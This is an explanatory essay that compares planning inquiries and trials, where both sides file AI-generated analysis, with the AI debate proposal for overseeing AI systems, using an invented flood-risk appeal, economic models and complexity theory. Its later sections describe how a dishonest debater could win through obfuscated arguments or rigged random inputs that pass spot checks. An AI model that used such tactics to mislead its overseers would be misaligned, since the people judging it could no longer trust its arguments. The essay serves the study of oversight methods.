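# Adjudication when both parties bring AI-generated analysis to a non-expert judge

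## The hearing, the lay decision-maker and the comparison with AI debate

Adjudication is the settling of a dispute by a neutral person with the authority to decide it. Many disputes turn on technical questions, such as whether a drug caused an injury or whether new houses will push floodwater into existing ones, and the person deciding often has no training in the field. That person may be a judge, a juror, a councillor on a committee or a planning inspector (the official who decides planning appeals in England and Wales). Each side presents its case and attacks the other's before the decision is made. Here, a non-expert judge is anyone who must decide a technical question without the training to analyse it unaided.

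Until a few years ago, a long technical case was expensive because somebody qualified had to write it. An AI system can now draft one in an afternoon for very little money. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes both developers and residents using AI in this way. AI-generated analysis means technical or legal argument, calculation or evidence that a party puts forward and that comes wholly or largely from an AI system. Whether it makes decisions better or worse matters to anyone with a case to bring, and also to AI safety researchers. AI debate, one proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, relies on a less knowledgeable person judging between two well-informed opponents.

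### An invented flood-risk appeal

Suppose a developer applies to build eighty houses on a field beside a small river. The council refuses permission, partly because of flooding, and the developer appeals. Residents of the street downstream oppose the scheme. The developer and the residents have each filed an AI-generated flood-risk analysis of about two hundred pages.

According to the developer's analysis, the new houses will stay dry in a flood of the size expected once in a hundred years, and building them will not raise the water anywhere else. According to the residents' analysis, a hundred-year flood would put thirty centimetres of water into existing homes. The analyses differ on two points. The culvert, the pipe that carries the river under the road, is clear in the developer's model and half blocked in the residents' model. The analyses also use different statistical methods to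 estimate the size of the hundred-year flood from a short river record. The inspector knows planning policy thoroughly but is not a hydrologist. Checking the maintenance log and looking inside the culvert with a torch would largely settle whether it is blocked, but no check that simple will settle which flood estimate is better.

Under the legal test in the government guidance *Flood risk and coastal change*, a scheme should fail if lower-risk sites are available, or if it cannot be made safe throughout its lifetime without increasing flood risk elsewhere. The developer supplies the site-specific assessment, which should identify its own sources of uncertainty. In a real case the inspector might also have neutral advice, since for some developments the council must consult the Environment Agency, the local flood authority or both, according to the official advice in *Review individual flood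 risk assessments*. In the invented case, their letters predate both analyses and address neither disputed point.

The appeal goes to an inquiry, the most formal of the three procedures. The Planning Inspectorate's *Criteria for determining the procedure for planning, enforcement, advertisement and discontinuance notice* (2022) reserves inquiries for cases such as those where an advocate needs to question the witnesses or the parties will bring large amounts of highly technical data. A written appeal would suit the example less well because, for most applications made from 1 April 2026, it admits only the evidence that the council had in front of it, according to the Planning Inspectorate's *Simpler, faster planning appeals are coming* (2026).

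### Who tests the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, the parties choose and present the evidence and a neutral person decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker leads the investigation and asks the questions. Planning appeals use both. *Hearings and Inquiries* (2023), the manual for inspectors at Planning and Environment Decisions Wales (PEDW), classes hearings as inquisitorial and inquiries as adversarial. At a hearing, the inspector leads a structured discussion, forbids formal cross-examination and carries the "inquisitorial burden", the duty to make sure that every point needed for the decision is properly tested. At an inquiry, the opposing party carries most of that burden.

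Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the other side. The Planning Inspectorate's *Guide to taking part in planning and listed building consent appeals* gives the usual order for an English inquiry. The council's witnesses go first, and the developer's advocate cross-examines each of them. The council's advocate may then re-examine the witness, but not to revisit clear answers. The developer's witnesses follow in the same way. The inspector can ask questions at any stage but normally waits until the advocates have finished. The developer makes the last closing statement.

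Residents can take part in two ways, and the choice affects how rigorously their analysis is tested. As ordinary interested people, they speak with the inspector's permission and need not answer questions about their evidence, although answering may add weight to it. With "Rule 6 status", they become a main party, file a full statement of case and call witnesses. The residents in the invented appeal have Rule 6 status, so one of them has to defend their two hundred pages of evidence as a witness.

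Even at an inquiry, the inspector is expected to test the evidence as well as hear it. PEDW tells inspectors to read the written evidence beforehand and note questions to raise if the opposing party does not. Where ministers have taken over an application that the council supports, inspectors should probe the parts of the case that might otherwise go unchallenged. But inspectors can only probe what looks doubtful to them, and a planner is unlikely to notice a weakness in the flood statistics if neither party mentions it.

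### Evidence, argument and experts

Lawyers separate evidence from argument. Evidence is material from which the decision-maker can find a fact, such as a river-level record, a photograph of the culvert, or the testimony of the person who measured it. Argument is a party's account of what the evidence amounts to. Most witnesses may only report what they know at first hand, but an expert witness may also give an opinion, because a non-expert judge can make little of the raw measurements alone. Under the Planning Inspectorate's *Procedural Guide* (2024), an expert's duty to help the inspector overrides any duty to the party paying them. Expert evidence should carry an endorsement that it contains the expert's true and professional opinions, and parties must supply their data and outline their methods and assumptions.

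An AI-written analysis fits this scheme badly. It can mix rainfall figures, expert opinion and arguments for refusal without any change of tone, and an AI system cannot appear as a witness. The person who submits the document answers for it, but may not know why it uses one statistical method rather than another. The Planning Inspectorate asks parties to disclose AI use when they submit material. This identifies where the text came from but does not show whether it is correct.

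The underlying difficulty is much older than AI. The people with the power to evaluate expert testimony know less about the subject than the people giving it, which Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the fundamental paradox of expert evidence. They quote the American judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how a jury could choose between two experts when it needed experts because it could not answer such questions itself. The *Daubert* litigation later made American federal judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. Hans and Saks also quote an appeal judge in that litigation, who wrote in 1995 that judges are "largely untrained in science" but must still resolve disputes among well-credentialed scientists.

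When the decision-maker cannot tell who is right, the burden of proof determines which side loses. A claimant in a civil court usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard. Planning practice is looser. Under PEDW's advice on hearings, the burden generally lies with whoever made the point. On flooding, though, the developer needs a finding that the scheme is safe, so an inspector who is still unsure after reading two long analyses has a reason to refuse. The residents could then win by raising enough doubt, even if they are wrong. Being able to produce plausible technical objections easily therefore probably helps them more than it helps the developer.

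### Courts, inquiries and regulators

The three settings differ most in how much technical knowledge the decision-makers have. Courts have the least, since their judges are typically generalists. Hans and Saks point out that in an American jury trial, non-expert judges screen the expert evidence for non-expert jurors. The parties usually hire the experts, and courts only occasionally appoint a neutral one.

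Planning inspectors are specialists in planning, but appeals routinely involve evidence on noise, traffic, ecology and financial viability, which PEDW singles out as the kind of material inspectors must take care to understand. For evidence outside an inspector's normal experience, Welsh ministers can appoint an assessor, a scientific or technical adviser who sits beside the inspector, weighs the specialist evidence and may draft findings on it. The inspector must personally adopt those findings and take full responsibility for them. An inquiry is less solemn than a trial. Inspectors can take evidence on oath, but PEDW considers this unlikely to be necessary at most ordinary planning inquiries unless the parties dispute the facts.

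Regulators often have their own scientists. Merrill (2000) observed that bodies assessing new medical treatments had historically relied on scientific experts to interpret the research, and that scientists were at least as influential as lawyers in environmental regulation. The panel at a regulatory hearing may therefore be able to have qualified staff review both sides' submissions before it decides. The term "non-expert judge" describes a juror exactly, an inspector on some issues, and a regulator only when the dispute goes beyond its staff's expertise.

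### AI debate and five shared assumptions

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Many rounds of training, in which a system plays against a copy of itself, are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, a hope that has a formal basis in complexity theory. The method depends on the researchers' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They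 say that experiments must determine whether the claim holds in any given setting.

They also compared debate with the courts. They noted that experts already explain details to judges and juries who know nothing of the field, and that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines. The comparison is imperfect because a barrister argues for the client, whereas the AI debaters choose what to argue and may both give the same answer. Also, one exposed flaw is enough to lose the proposed game, but an inspector who learned that the developer was wrong about the culvert would go on to ask whether the scheme was acceptable anyway, perhaps on condition that somebody keeps the culvert clear.

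Still, a trial and an AI debate lean on the same five assumptions.

1. Under attack from an opponent, a true position is easier to defend than a false one. This is the truth advantage. If the culvert really is half blocked, a witness who swears that it is clear should sooner or later run into a photograph.
2. The two sides have similar skill, information and resources; they are matched advocates. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. They can match the debaters by using the same system twice. An inquiry has no such remedy, and a barrister may face a retired teacher with a folder.
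3. The judge can follow the decisive point. A debate should narrow until the disagreement comes down to a step simple enough for the judge to check. The culvert is a step of that kind, and the choice of statistical method may never become one.
4. The judge has enough attention to read what the parties file. Debaters work to a limit. The Planning Inspectorate wants statements of case to stay under 3,000 words in normal circumstances, and a summary of any witness's written evidence longer than 1,500, but the data and modelling come attached as supporting documents.
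5. Falsehoods come to light and cost the liar something. A debater loses the game. A party to a planning appeal may have to pay another's expenses, though only those that its unreasonable behaviour directly caused.

AI drafting helps a residents' group that could never have paid a hydrologist come closer to matching the developer, but it also gives the inspector twice as much to read. Fluent technical prose used to be weak evidence that somebody competent had spent time on the problem. Now that it isn't, more depends on verification, which means checking a claim against a source or a calculation rather than judging how convincing it sounds.

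### What would count as a better decision

At least four things can improve or worsen, and each needs its own measure. Accuracy is how well the decision matches the facts, such as whether the water would actually reach the kitchens. Delay is how long the parties wait for an answer. Cost includes what the parties spend and the hours of inspectors, judges and council officers. The fourth is who gets heard, meaning whether people with something relevant to contribute can put it in a form that the decision-maker will take into account.

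AI can help on one measure and hurt on another. In *Are we consulting with people*, the Royal Town Planning Institute says AI-drafted objections are a real burden on stretched planning officers, but declines to treat them as simply a problem, since they may also be a form of participation. Not all decision-makers put accuracy first. In *Science in the Courtroom*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a judge describes the primary objective as a fair and timely decision, with the more modest scientific requirement that it fall within the bounds of sound knowledge.

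Delay is the easiest of the four to measure, and the Planning Inspectorate's quarterly appeal statistics (2026) concentrate on it. Accuracy is by far the hardest to measure. Inspectors allowed 32% of ordinary planning appeals in the year to March 2026. If that share rose to 40% next year, nobody could tell from the number whether inspectors had become better or worse at judging evidence.

Individual cases seldom help, because the right answer rarely becomes known. If the inspector dismisses the invented appeal, nobody builds the houses or finds out whether they would have flooded the street. If the inspector allows it, the chance of no hundred-year flood in the first thirty years is about three in four (0.99^30), so thirty years without one would be likely under either analysis. A High Court challenge does not supply the answer either. If it succeeds, the appeal goes back to the Inspectorate,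 and the inspector who decides it again may reach the same result for different reasons.

Hearings in which both sides are known to have relied on AI for the decisive technical point are still scarce, so evidence has to come from several kinds of sources. An experimenter can set a question with a known answer and count how often the judge gets it right, but the experiment leaves out most features of a real inquiry. Court and planning records describe real disputes with money at stake, but they almost never show who was right.

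## Economic models of trials and the effect of cheaper argument

Real disputes seldom reveal who was right, so economists have studied trials as games in which they fix the right answer at the start. Two parties know more than the judge, each chooses what to file, and the judge applies some rule to the filings to reach a decision. The economist works out what each party would do in its own interest and compares the resulting decision with the truth. These models are useful for identifying which features of a dispute make rival advocates informative, and for predicting what happens if AI changes those features. Most of them predate AI drafting by decades, and none is evidence of how actual judges behave.

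### Why rival advocates can inform a judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can depend on people who have a stake in the outcome. In their model, the parties may be silent or vague, but they cannot get away with a false statement because the decision-maker can check it. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but omits that it fails a stricter one.

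Suppose a claimant has lost £40,000, and the judge knows nothing about the loss. The defendant would gain by proving the true figure if the judge were about to award £60,000, as would the claimant if the award were going to be £20,000. Every wrong award hurts one of the two parties, and that party has the proof, so the judge ends up making the right award. The judge needs no expertise beyond the ability to check the proof. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for this result is that, whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known.

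Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sophisticated judge may not need competition, because the judge can treat a party's silence about a fact as a sign that the fact is bad for that party. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

In the invented flood-risk appeal, the culvert meets these conditions because either side can produce a photograph of it. The flood statistics don't meet them, because neither side knows the true size of a hundred-year flood and the inspector could not check a proof of it. Opposed interests also don't help if both sides have missed the same error. Bauer (2026) argues in *Three Ceilings* that a checker built on the same AI model as a document's author cannot detect the errors they share. Two parties who draft with the same system could have this problem.

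Often neither party can prove its point. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears the two sides. The adversarial procedure did strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator who heard both sides could use the burden of proof to learn something from a seemingly inconclusive contest.

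In a simplified example, the culvert is equally likely to be clear or blocked. If it is clear, the developer has a 90% chance of holding proof. If it is blocked, the residents have a 30% chance. When nobody produces proof, the inspector should conclude that the culvert is probably blocked, because this happens 70% of the time with a blocked culvert and only 10% of the time with a clear one. This rule is wrong only when the culvert is clear and the developer has no proof, which is 5% of the time. An inspector who investigated alone, with a 60% chance of finding the answer and a guess otherwise, would be wrong 20% of the time. The benefit in this example comes entirely from the difference between the parties' chances of holding proof. If each had a 60% chance, the inspector who heard them would also be wrong 20% of the time.

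To use the rule, the inspector has to know which party was better placed to find proof, and has to notice that the proof is missing. Missing proof is harder to notice when a party that has none can file two hundred pages of analysis instead of staying silent.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. In its model, pay can depend only on the final decision, and evidence can support either of two opposite changes to the status quo. A neutral investigator who works hard and finds evidence for both changes leaves the status quo in place, and so does an idle one who finds nothing. A payment tied to the decision therefore can't reward the hard-working investigator without also rewarding the idle one. Two advocates, each paid when their own cause succeeds, both have a reason to search. The drawback is that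 advocates would rather hide evidence that helps the other side. The argument also assumes that the judge gives weight to the evidence found. If fluent text can persuade the judge without it, a party can save the expense of investigating.

### Selective evidence and what it costs

A jury may be much less astute than Shin's arbitrator. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modeled a jury that treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side has selected it. They found that this jury still reaches the decision that full information would give, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

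Botelho explains the model with coin flips. The coin's chance of landing heads represents the truth, which both parties know and the jury does not. Each party pays for every flip it makes. The claimant shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails.

The result depends on what each item of evidence costs. Suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time and a flip costs £100. The claimant pays £133 on average for each head, and the defendant pays £400 for each tail. If each side continues until another item would cost more than it is worth, the claimant shows three heads for every tail the defendant shows, and the jury correctly estimates 75%. If the jury starts with a prejudice equivalent to a few extra heads, its estimate stays the same, because the claimant stops that many heads sooner.

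So the truth comes out because the side it favours can find supporting evidence more cheaply. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a theory of regulation on a similar link, in which the cost of a party's evidence depends on how that party actually behaved. The cost of AI-generated argument may not depend on the truth in this way. If every item costs both sides the same, whatever the truth, both sides in the coin example produce the same number of items and the jury estimates 50% for any coin.

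The type of prejudice also matters. Botelho reports that when Farmer and Pecorino changed the model so that the jury multiplies the weight of one side's evidence, competition failed to remove the bias and in some circumstances made it worse. For example, a jury that gave heads double weight would estimate that a fair coin lands heads 67% of the time. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, later reached the more guarded conclusion that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial system dominates, since the parties have better information but an idealised investigator is neutral.

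### Cheaper exaggeration

The parties in these models can hide evidence but cannot invent it. *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) lets them invent it. Both parties know the true damages, and each submits a figure to the judge. Each submission has a fixed cost plus one that rises with the square of the figure's distance from the truth, because false documents get harder to produce and experts charge more for a bigger distortion. The judge knows how these costs work and corrects for the distortion.

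An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone. In the least wasteful equilibrium, a party heard alone exaggerates by one unit. If the judge hears both parties, each exaggerates by half a unit, because each submission has half the influence. If a unit is £10,000 and the true damages are £100,000, the claimant asks for £105,000, the defendant offers £95,000, and the judge averages the two to reach the correct figure. Hearing both sides costs less in total than hearing one if the fixed cost of a submission is below a quarter of a unit, or £2,500 here. If the second party can respond to the first party's figure, there is also an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because an exaggerated claim would provoke an exaggerated reply.

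Emons and Fluet mention free falsification only as a limiting case, in which the parties' information becomes purely private. Lowering the cost in their equations shows what would happen before that limit. If AI made exaggeration ten times cheaper for both parties, for example, the claimant would now ask for £150,000 and the defendant would offer £50,000. The judge would still get the right answer by averaging, but each party would spend £12,500 on exaggeration instead of £1,250, because the extra exaggeration costs more than the cheaper tool saves.

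The result is worse if only the claimant has the cheaper tool and the judge does not know. The two figures are then £150,000 and £95,000, and the judge awards £122,500. The judge in the original model avoids this mistake because everyone knows how easily each party can falsify evidence. An inspector reading two polished reports may have little idea how easily each party can do so.

Cheaper submissions can also make decisions more accurate. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a dispute in which the parties decide for themselves whether to testify. At most one does, and neither does when the true damages differ from the judge's initial estimate by less than the fixed cost of testifying. Suppose the initial estimate is £100,000 and the fixed cost is £20,000. A claimant who is owed £115,000 stays silent and receives £100,000. If the fixed cost falls to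 £2,000, the claimant testifies, exaggerates somewhat, and receives the correct £115,000.

### Two interpretations of the same evidence

In the dispute over flood statistics, by contrast, both sides have the same short river record and disagree about what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled such disputes in *Adversarial decision-making*. Each party offers a statistical model of the shared evidence, and a court that could not have built either model chooses between them. A party that moves further from the best interpretation is less likely to win but gets more if it does.

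If the court can tell perfectly which model fits the evidence better, both parties offer the best-fitting model, because a more extreme one would lose to a rival slightly closer to the evidence. When the court makes errors, both parties skew their models in their own favour. In the paper's worked example, damages lie on a scale from zero to one, the evidence consists of two readings, 0.2 and 0.5, and the best estimate is 0.349. The claimant argues for 0.507 and the defendant for 0.253. The claimant wins 43% of the time, so the average award is 0.362.

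The bias favours the party with the weaker evidence, here the claimant. That party takes the more extreme position and presents the evidence as less informative than it is. The average bias is only 0.013, but the errors in individual cases are much larger. Since the court picks one of the two models, each award is wrong by either 0.10 or 0.16.

Froeb and colleagues found that the bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or as the court gets better at comparing the models. Another thousand pages of argument about the same river record would not add evidence and could make the comparison harder. When the court cannot distinguish the models at all, it chooses at random, and both parties make the most extreme claim available.

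### A contest in pages

That model's formula for the court's errors is also the formula for a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, similarly modelled success in a lawsuit as depending on the true degree of fault and each side's effort. A simple version shows what might happen when pages cost less to produce. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any court.

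Let t measure the merit of the deserving side's case, on a scale where 0.5 means no advantage and 1 means certain victory. The deserving side files x pages and its opponent files y. The deserving side wins with probability

p = tx / (tx + (1 − t)y)

When t is 0.6, one page from the party with the truth on its side has as much weight as one and a half pages from its opponent. The model assumes this advantage, so it cannot show that it exists.

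The winner gains stakes worth V, and a page costs c. Each side adds pages until one more would cost as much as the extra chance of winning is worth:

t(1 − t)yV / (tx + (1 − t)y)² = c for the deserving side

t(1 − t)xV / (tx + (1 − t)y)² = c for its opponent

Both equations hold only if x equals y, and each side then files t(1 − t)V/c pages. With stakes of £100,000 and a cost of £100 a page, that is 240 pages each. If AI cuts the cost to £10 a page, each side files 2,400 pages and still spends £24,000, because the whole saving goes into longer documents. The deserving side still wins 60% of the time.

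An article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology makes the same argument in words. Legal outcomes often depend on the quality of each side's work relative to the other's, so when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work for the same result. The article cites the digitisation of documents as a precedent. Digitisation could have made it cheaper for litigants to search each other's files, but litigators instead exploited the growing number of documents.

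The deserving side's chance of winning depends on how its costs compare with its opponent's. When costs are equal, its chance is 0.6. If it pays five times as much per page as its opponent, it files a fifth as many pages and its chance falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 5), or about 0.23.

| Cost per page: deserving side / opponent | Pages: deserving side / opponent | Spending by each side | Deserving side's chance |
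|---|---|---|---|
| £100 / £100 | 240 / 240 | £24,000 | 0.60 |
| £10 / £10 | 2,400 / 2,400 | £24,000 | 0.60 |
| £100 / £20 | 178 / 888 | £17,750 | 0.23 |
| £20 / £20 | 1,200 / 1,200 | £24,000 | 0.60 |
| £20 / £100 | 519 / 104 | £10,380 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that a fairer contest does not always give a better decision. When the deserving side has the cheaper pages, it wins 88% of the time, and equal costs would reduce that to 60%. If the disadvantaged side is right in half of all disputes, equal costs raise the overall share of correct decisions from about 56% to 60%. The gain is larger where the disadvantaged side is usually right, but both sides spend more in an even contest than in a lopsided one.

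The parties can differ in wealth as well as in cost per page. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that spending on investigation under an adversarial procedure depends mainly on individual wealth, which can produce large inequalities. Cheaper drafting does little for a party who cannot afford to investigate the facts, for example by having a river surveyed.

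AI debate uses matched advocates, so it resembles the rows with equal costs, where the deserving side's chance of winning is t. If t is 0.5 or lower for the question in dispute, a debate between perfectly matched debaters does not help the judge decide.

The judge in this contest reads everything. At two minutes a page, the original 480 pages take 16 hours, and the later 4,800 take 160 hours, or four working weeks. According to an article in Lawfare, the speed of human decision-makers limits how much AI can accelerate legal work. A judge could instead read a fair sample with the same care per page, and the 60% would still hold. But if hurried reading makes merit harder to see, t moves towards 0.5.

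Emons and Fluet considered a judge who announces in advance some chance of leaving the reports unread. The parties exaggerate less because the effort may be wasted. But when the judge leaves the reports unread, the decision rests only on the judge's initial guess.

### Who decides to file

Lower costs also lead people to go to court who would otherwise have done nothing. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models someone with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Going alone is worth it only if the value of the claim, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of drafting. For example, if someone has a 25% chance of winning and drafting costs them the equivalent of £2,000, the claim must be worth more than £8,000. If AI reduces the drafting cost to £500, that threshold falls to £2,000.

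The same reduction makes an £8,000 claim worth filing with only about a 6% chance of winning. Cheaper drafting therefore makes both strong small claims and weak large ones worth filing. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that merit may matter less in the decision to file as complaints become cheaper to produce. *AI and the law* (2024) argues that cheaper litigation will increase demand for courts, although AI should also help lawyers write more complete contracts, which would reduce that demand.

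Even if judges are as accurate as before, the mix of sound and unsound claims affects what share of successful claims are sound. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that share. Suppose a judge correctly decides 80% of sound claims and 80% of unsound ones, and 50 of 100 claims are sound. The judge upholds 40 sound claims and 10 unsound ones, so 80% of successful claims are sound.

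Now add 100 unsound claims, so that only a quarter of filings are sound. The judge upholds the same 40 sound claims but 30 unsound ones. The share of successful claims that are sound is

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

or 57%. To return it to 80%, the judge would have to be right about 92% of the time, with twice as many cases to decide. Easier entry need not have this effect. If half of the extra claims were sound, the share would stay at 80% and 40 more people with sound claims would win.

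### What the models predict

Decisions should improve where AI narrows a gap in resources between the parties, particularly if the poorer side is often right and the judge can check the disputed point. If AI is narrowing the gap, court records should show people without lawyers doing better against represented opponents in comparable cases. If they file more and longer documents but win no more often, either the gap was not mainly in drafting or AI has not closed it.

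Where both sides could already afford lawyers and experts, AI should make filings longer without changing who wins. Total spending should fall by a much smaller percentage than the cost per page. Judges will probably either take longer to decide or give each page less attention, and less attention would probably lead to more mistakes.

Where AI mostly makes disputes easier to start, filings should rise, and the success rate should fall if the new claims are weaker. In the Bayes illustration, the success rate falls from 50% to 35%. Filing statistics can show such a drop, but worse drafting or less patient judges could also cause it.

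False claims that are easy to produce should do the most damage where the judge cannot check them and does not realise how easily a party could have made them. They should do less damage where a photograph or a simple calculation can settle the question, or where the opponent has time to answer. Laboratory experiments can test this most directly because the experimenter can vary what each side is able to say.

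## The theory of AI debate and the conditions it needs

In the contest in pages, the modeller chose a number for the advantage of having the truth on one's side. The theory of AI debate is an attempt to explain where such an advantage could come from. It draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Most results in debate theory are theorems about idealised debaters and judges, and only some of the conditions in these theorems have even rough equivalents in a hearing.

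### How one line of argument can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has no reply left that would change the judge's mind.

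The debaters have not compared the beaches or listed the other destinations. Those arguments belong to a huge tree with a branch for every possible reply, and the judge has followed only one path through it. If both debaters are strong and always choose their best reply, the end of that path is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner who cannot assess a professional's move in the board game Go can still count the score at the end.

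A numerical example based on the flood-risk appeal illustrates the method. Suppose the developer says that 1.2 million cubic metres of water would run off the land upstream in a hundred-year storm. That total is the sum of 4,096 figures, one for each hectare. The residents believe the total is 1.6 million, and the inspector doesn't have time to check all the figures.

1. The developer divides the land in two and states the run-off from each half. The inspector checks only that the two figures add up to 1.2 million.
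2. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the residents say which.
3. The developer divides that half again, and the residents choose again. After twelve rounds, one hectare is left.
4. The inspector checks that hectare. Eighty millimetres of rain on 10,000 square metres is 800 cubic metres, and if half of it runs off, the answer is 400. The developer has claimed 300, and loses.

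An honest developer would win, because the residents could not find a half with a wrong figure. The example, adapted from a procedure that Irving and colleagues give for counting prime numbers, also shows how lying could be harder than refuting a lie. After giving one false total, the developer has to give a false figure in every later round, while the residents only have to choose the half that is wrong. Doubling the amount of land would add only one round.

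Debate requires a disagreement that can be split into parts, ending with one the judge can check. The choice between two statistical methods for a short river record doesn't obviously split this way. Randomness causes another problem, which Irving and colleagues left unsolved. Suppose the developer's estimate came from simulating thousands of years of random weather. A dishonest developer could pick the random numbers so that the whole sequence was extremely improbable but each day's rain was plausible, so an inspector who checked any one day would find nothing wrong.

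### What the complexity result means

Suppose a judge can do a moderate amount of work, meaning an amount that grows as a polynomial (a fixed power, such as the square) of the size of the question. The questions that such a judge can answer alone form the class P. If an adviser may supply a solution for the judge to check, the class is NP. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes if

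∃x H(q, x)

which means that some statement x exists that makes the judge, H, say yes. With an opponent who may reply, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice now needs a statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further round adds another layer. When the number of rounds may grow with the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

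Applied loosely to an inquiry, the result suggests that one expert can help an inspector only with claims the inspector could check after seeing the working, while two opposed experts could help the same inspector judge much harder claims. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on work within their ability. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Later theorists have mostly tried to relax one of these assumptions at a time.

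### Where the game departs from litigation

Irving and colleagues stress that nobody in their game has to defend a falsehood, because debaters choose their positions and may agree. A developer's barrister, by contrast, cannot decide mid-case to agree with the residents. An expert witness has more freedom to concede a point, though the client may not hire that expert again.

The rule that a debater loses if one flaw is exposed keeps debates short, because answering every argument would mean covering the whole tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find the rule unnatural. A judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after learning that a duller one was misleading. The rule also works poorly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters in such cases state their confidence in each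 piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

Under the rules of the debate game, a debater who switches to a new argument admits defeat. The statement of case at an inquiry is milder, but it also commits each party to a position early. In Irving and colleagues' small test with images of digits, liars did much worse when they had to name their answer at the start. A debater can also win by defending the view that nobody can settle the question. An inspector in that position still has to decide the appeal, and falls back on the burden of proof.

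Researchers could even give each debater access to the other's internal calculations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. Courts, by contrast, protect what clients tell their lawyers. But human witnesses have reputations and professional bodies to think about, while Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems.

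Irving and colleagues hoped to learn from legal argument, but some findings from the courts would transfer to AI debate more easily than others. Evidence that barristers often mislead judges would be only weak evidence about AI debaters that are free to concede. But AI debate has the same problem as the courts if jurors often fail to follow the decisive step even after a good explanation.

### Errors that nobody can find

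The residents won the run-off debate because they could always tell which half was wrong, but an opponent often cannot. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked in 2019 for ways to get correct answers from experts when the person evaluating them is not an expert. In 2020, Barnes described what became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in practice.

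Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, repeat Barnes's example. Alice claims that a number of, say, six hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number of this kind. He has to guess, and he will probably choose an interval that contains no factor. The debate then ends there and Alice wins, even though both debaters knew that her original claim was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation arose in earlier experiments without anyone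 designing it.

A flood model could put the residents in Bob's position. Suppose the developer's model, run with the rainfall from a storm five years ago, leaves the street dry, but the residents have photographs of it under water. Something in the two hundred pages is wrong, and it could be any of several hundred settings. Under the rules of the recursive debate, the residents would lose because they can't identify the faulty setting. An inspector can reject the model because it contradicts the photographs. This freedom is an advantage of human hearings, but it depends on the photographs, without which the residents would have only a suspicion that the model was wrong.

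### Three theoretical replies

One solution is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a version of debate in which the debaters have limited computing power and an honest one can always win efficiently, but a debater must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a piece of software, this would mean documentation that already answers every plausible criticism. The nearest equivalent at an inquiry is the requirement to supply data and outline methods. AI makes long documentation easy to produce, but two hundred pages meet the condition only if a person could judge every step in them.

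Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the short path through the tree but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong Bob was.

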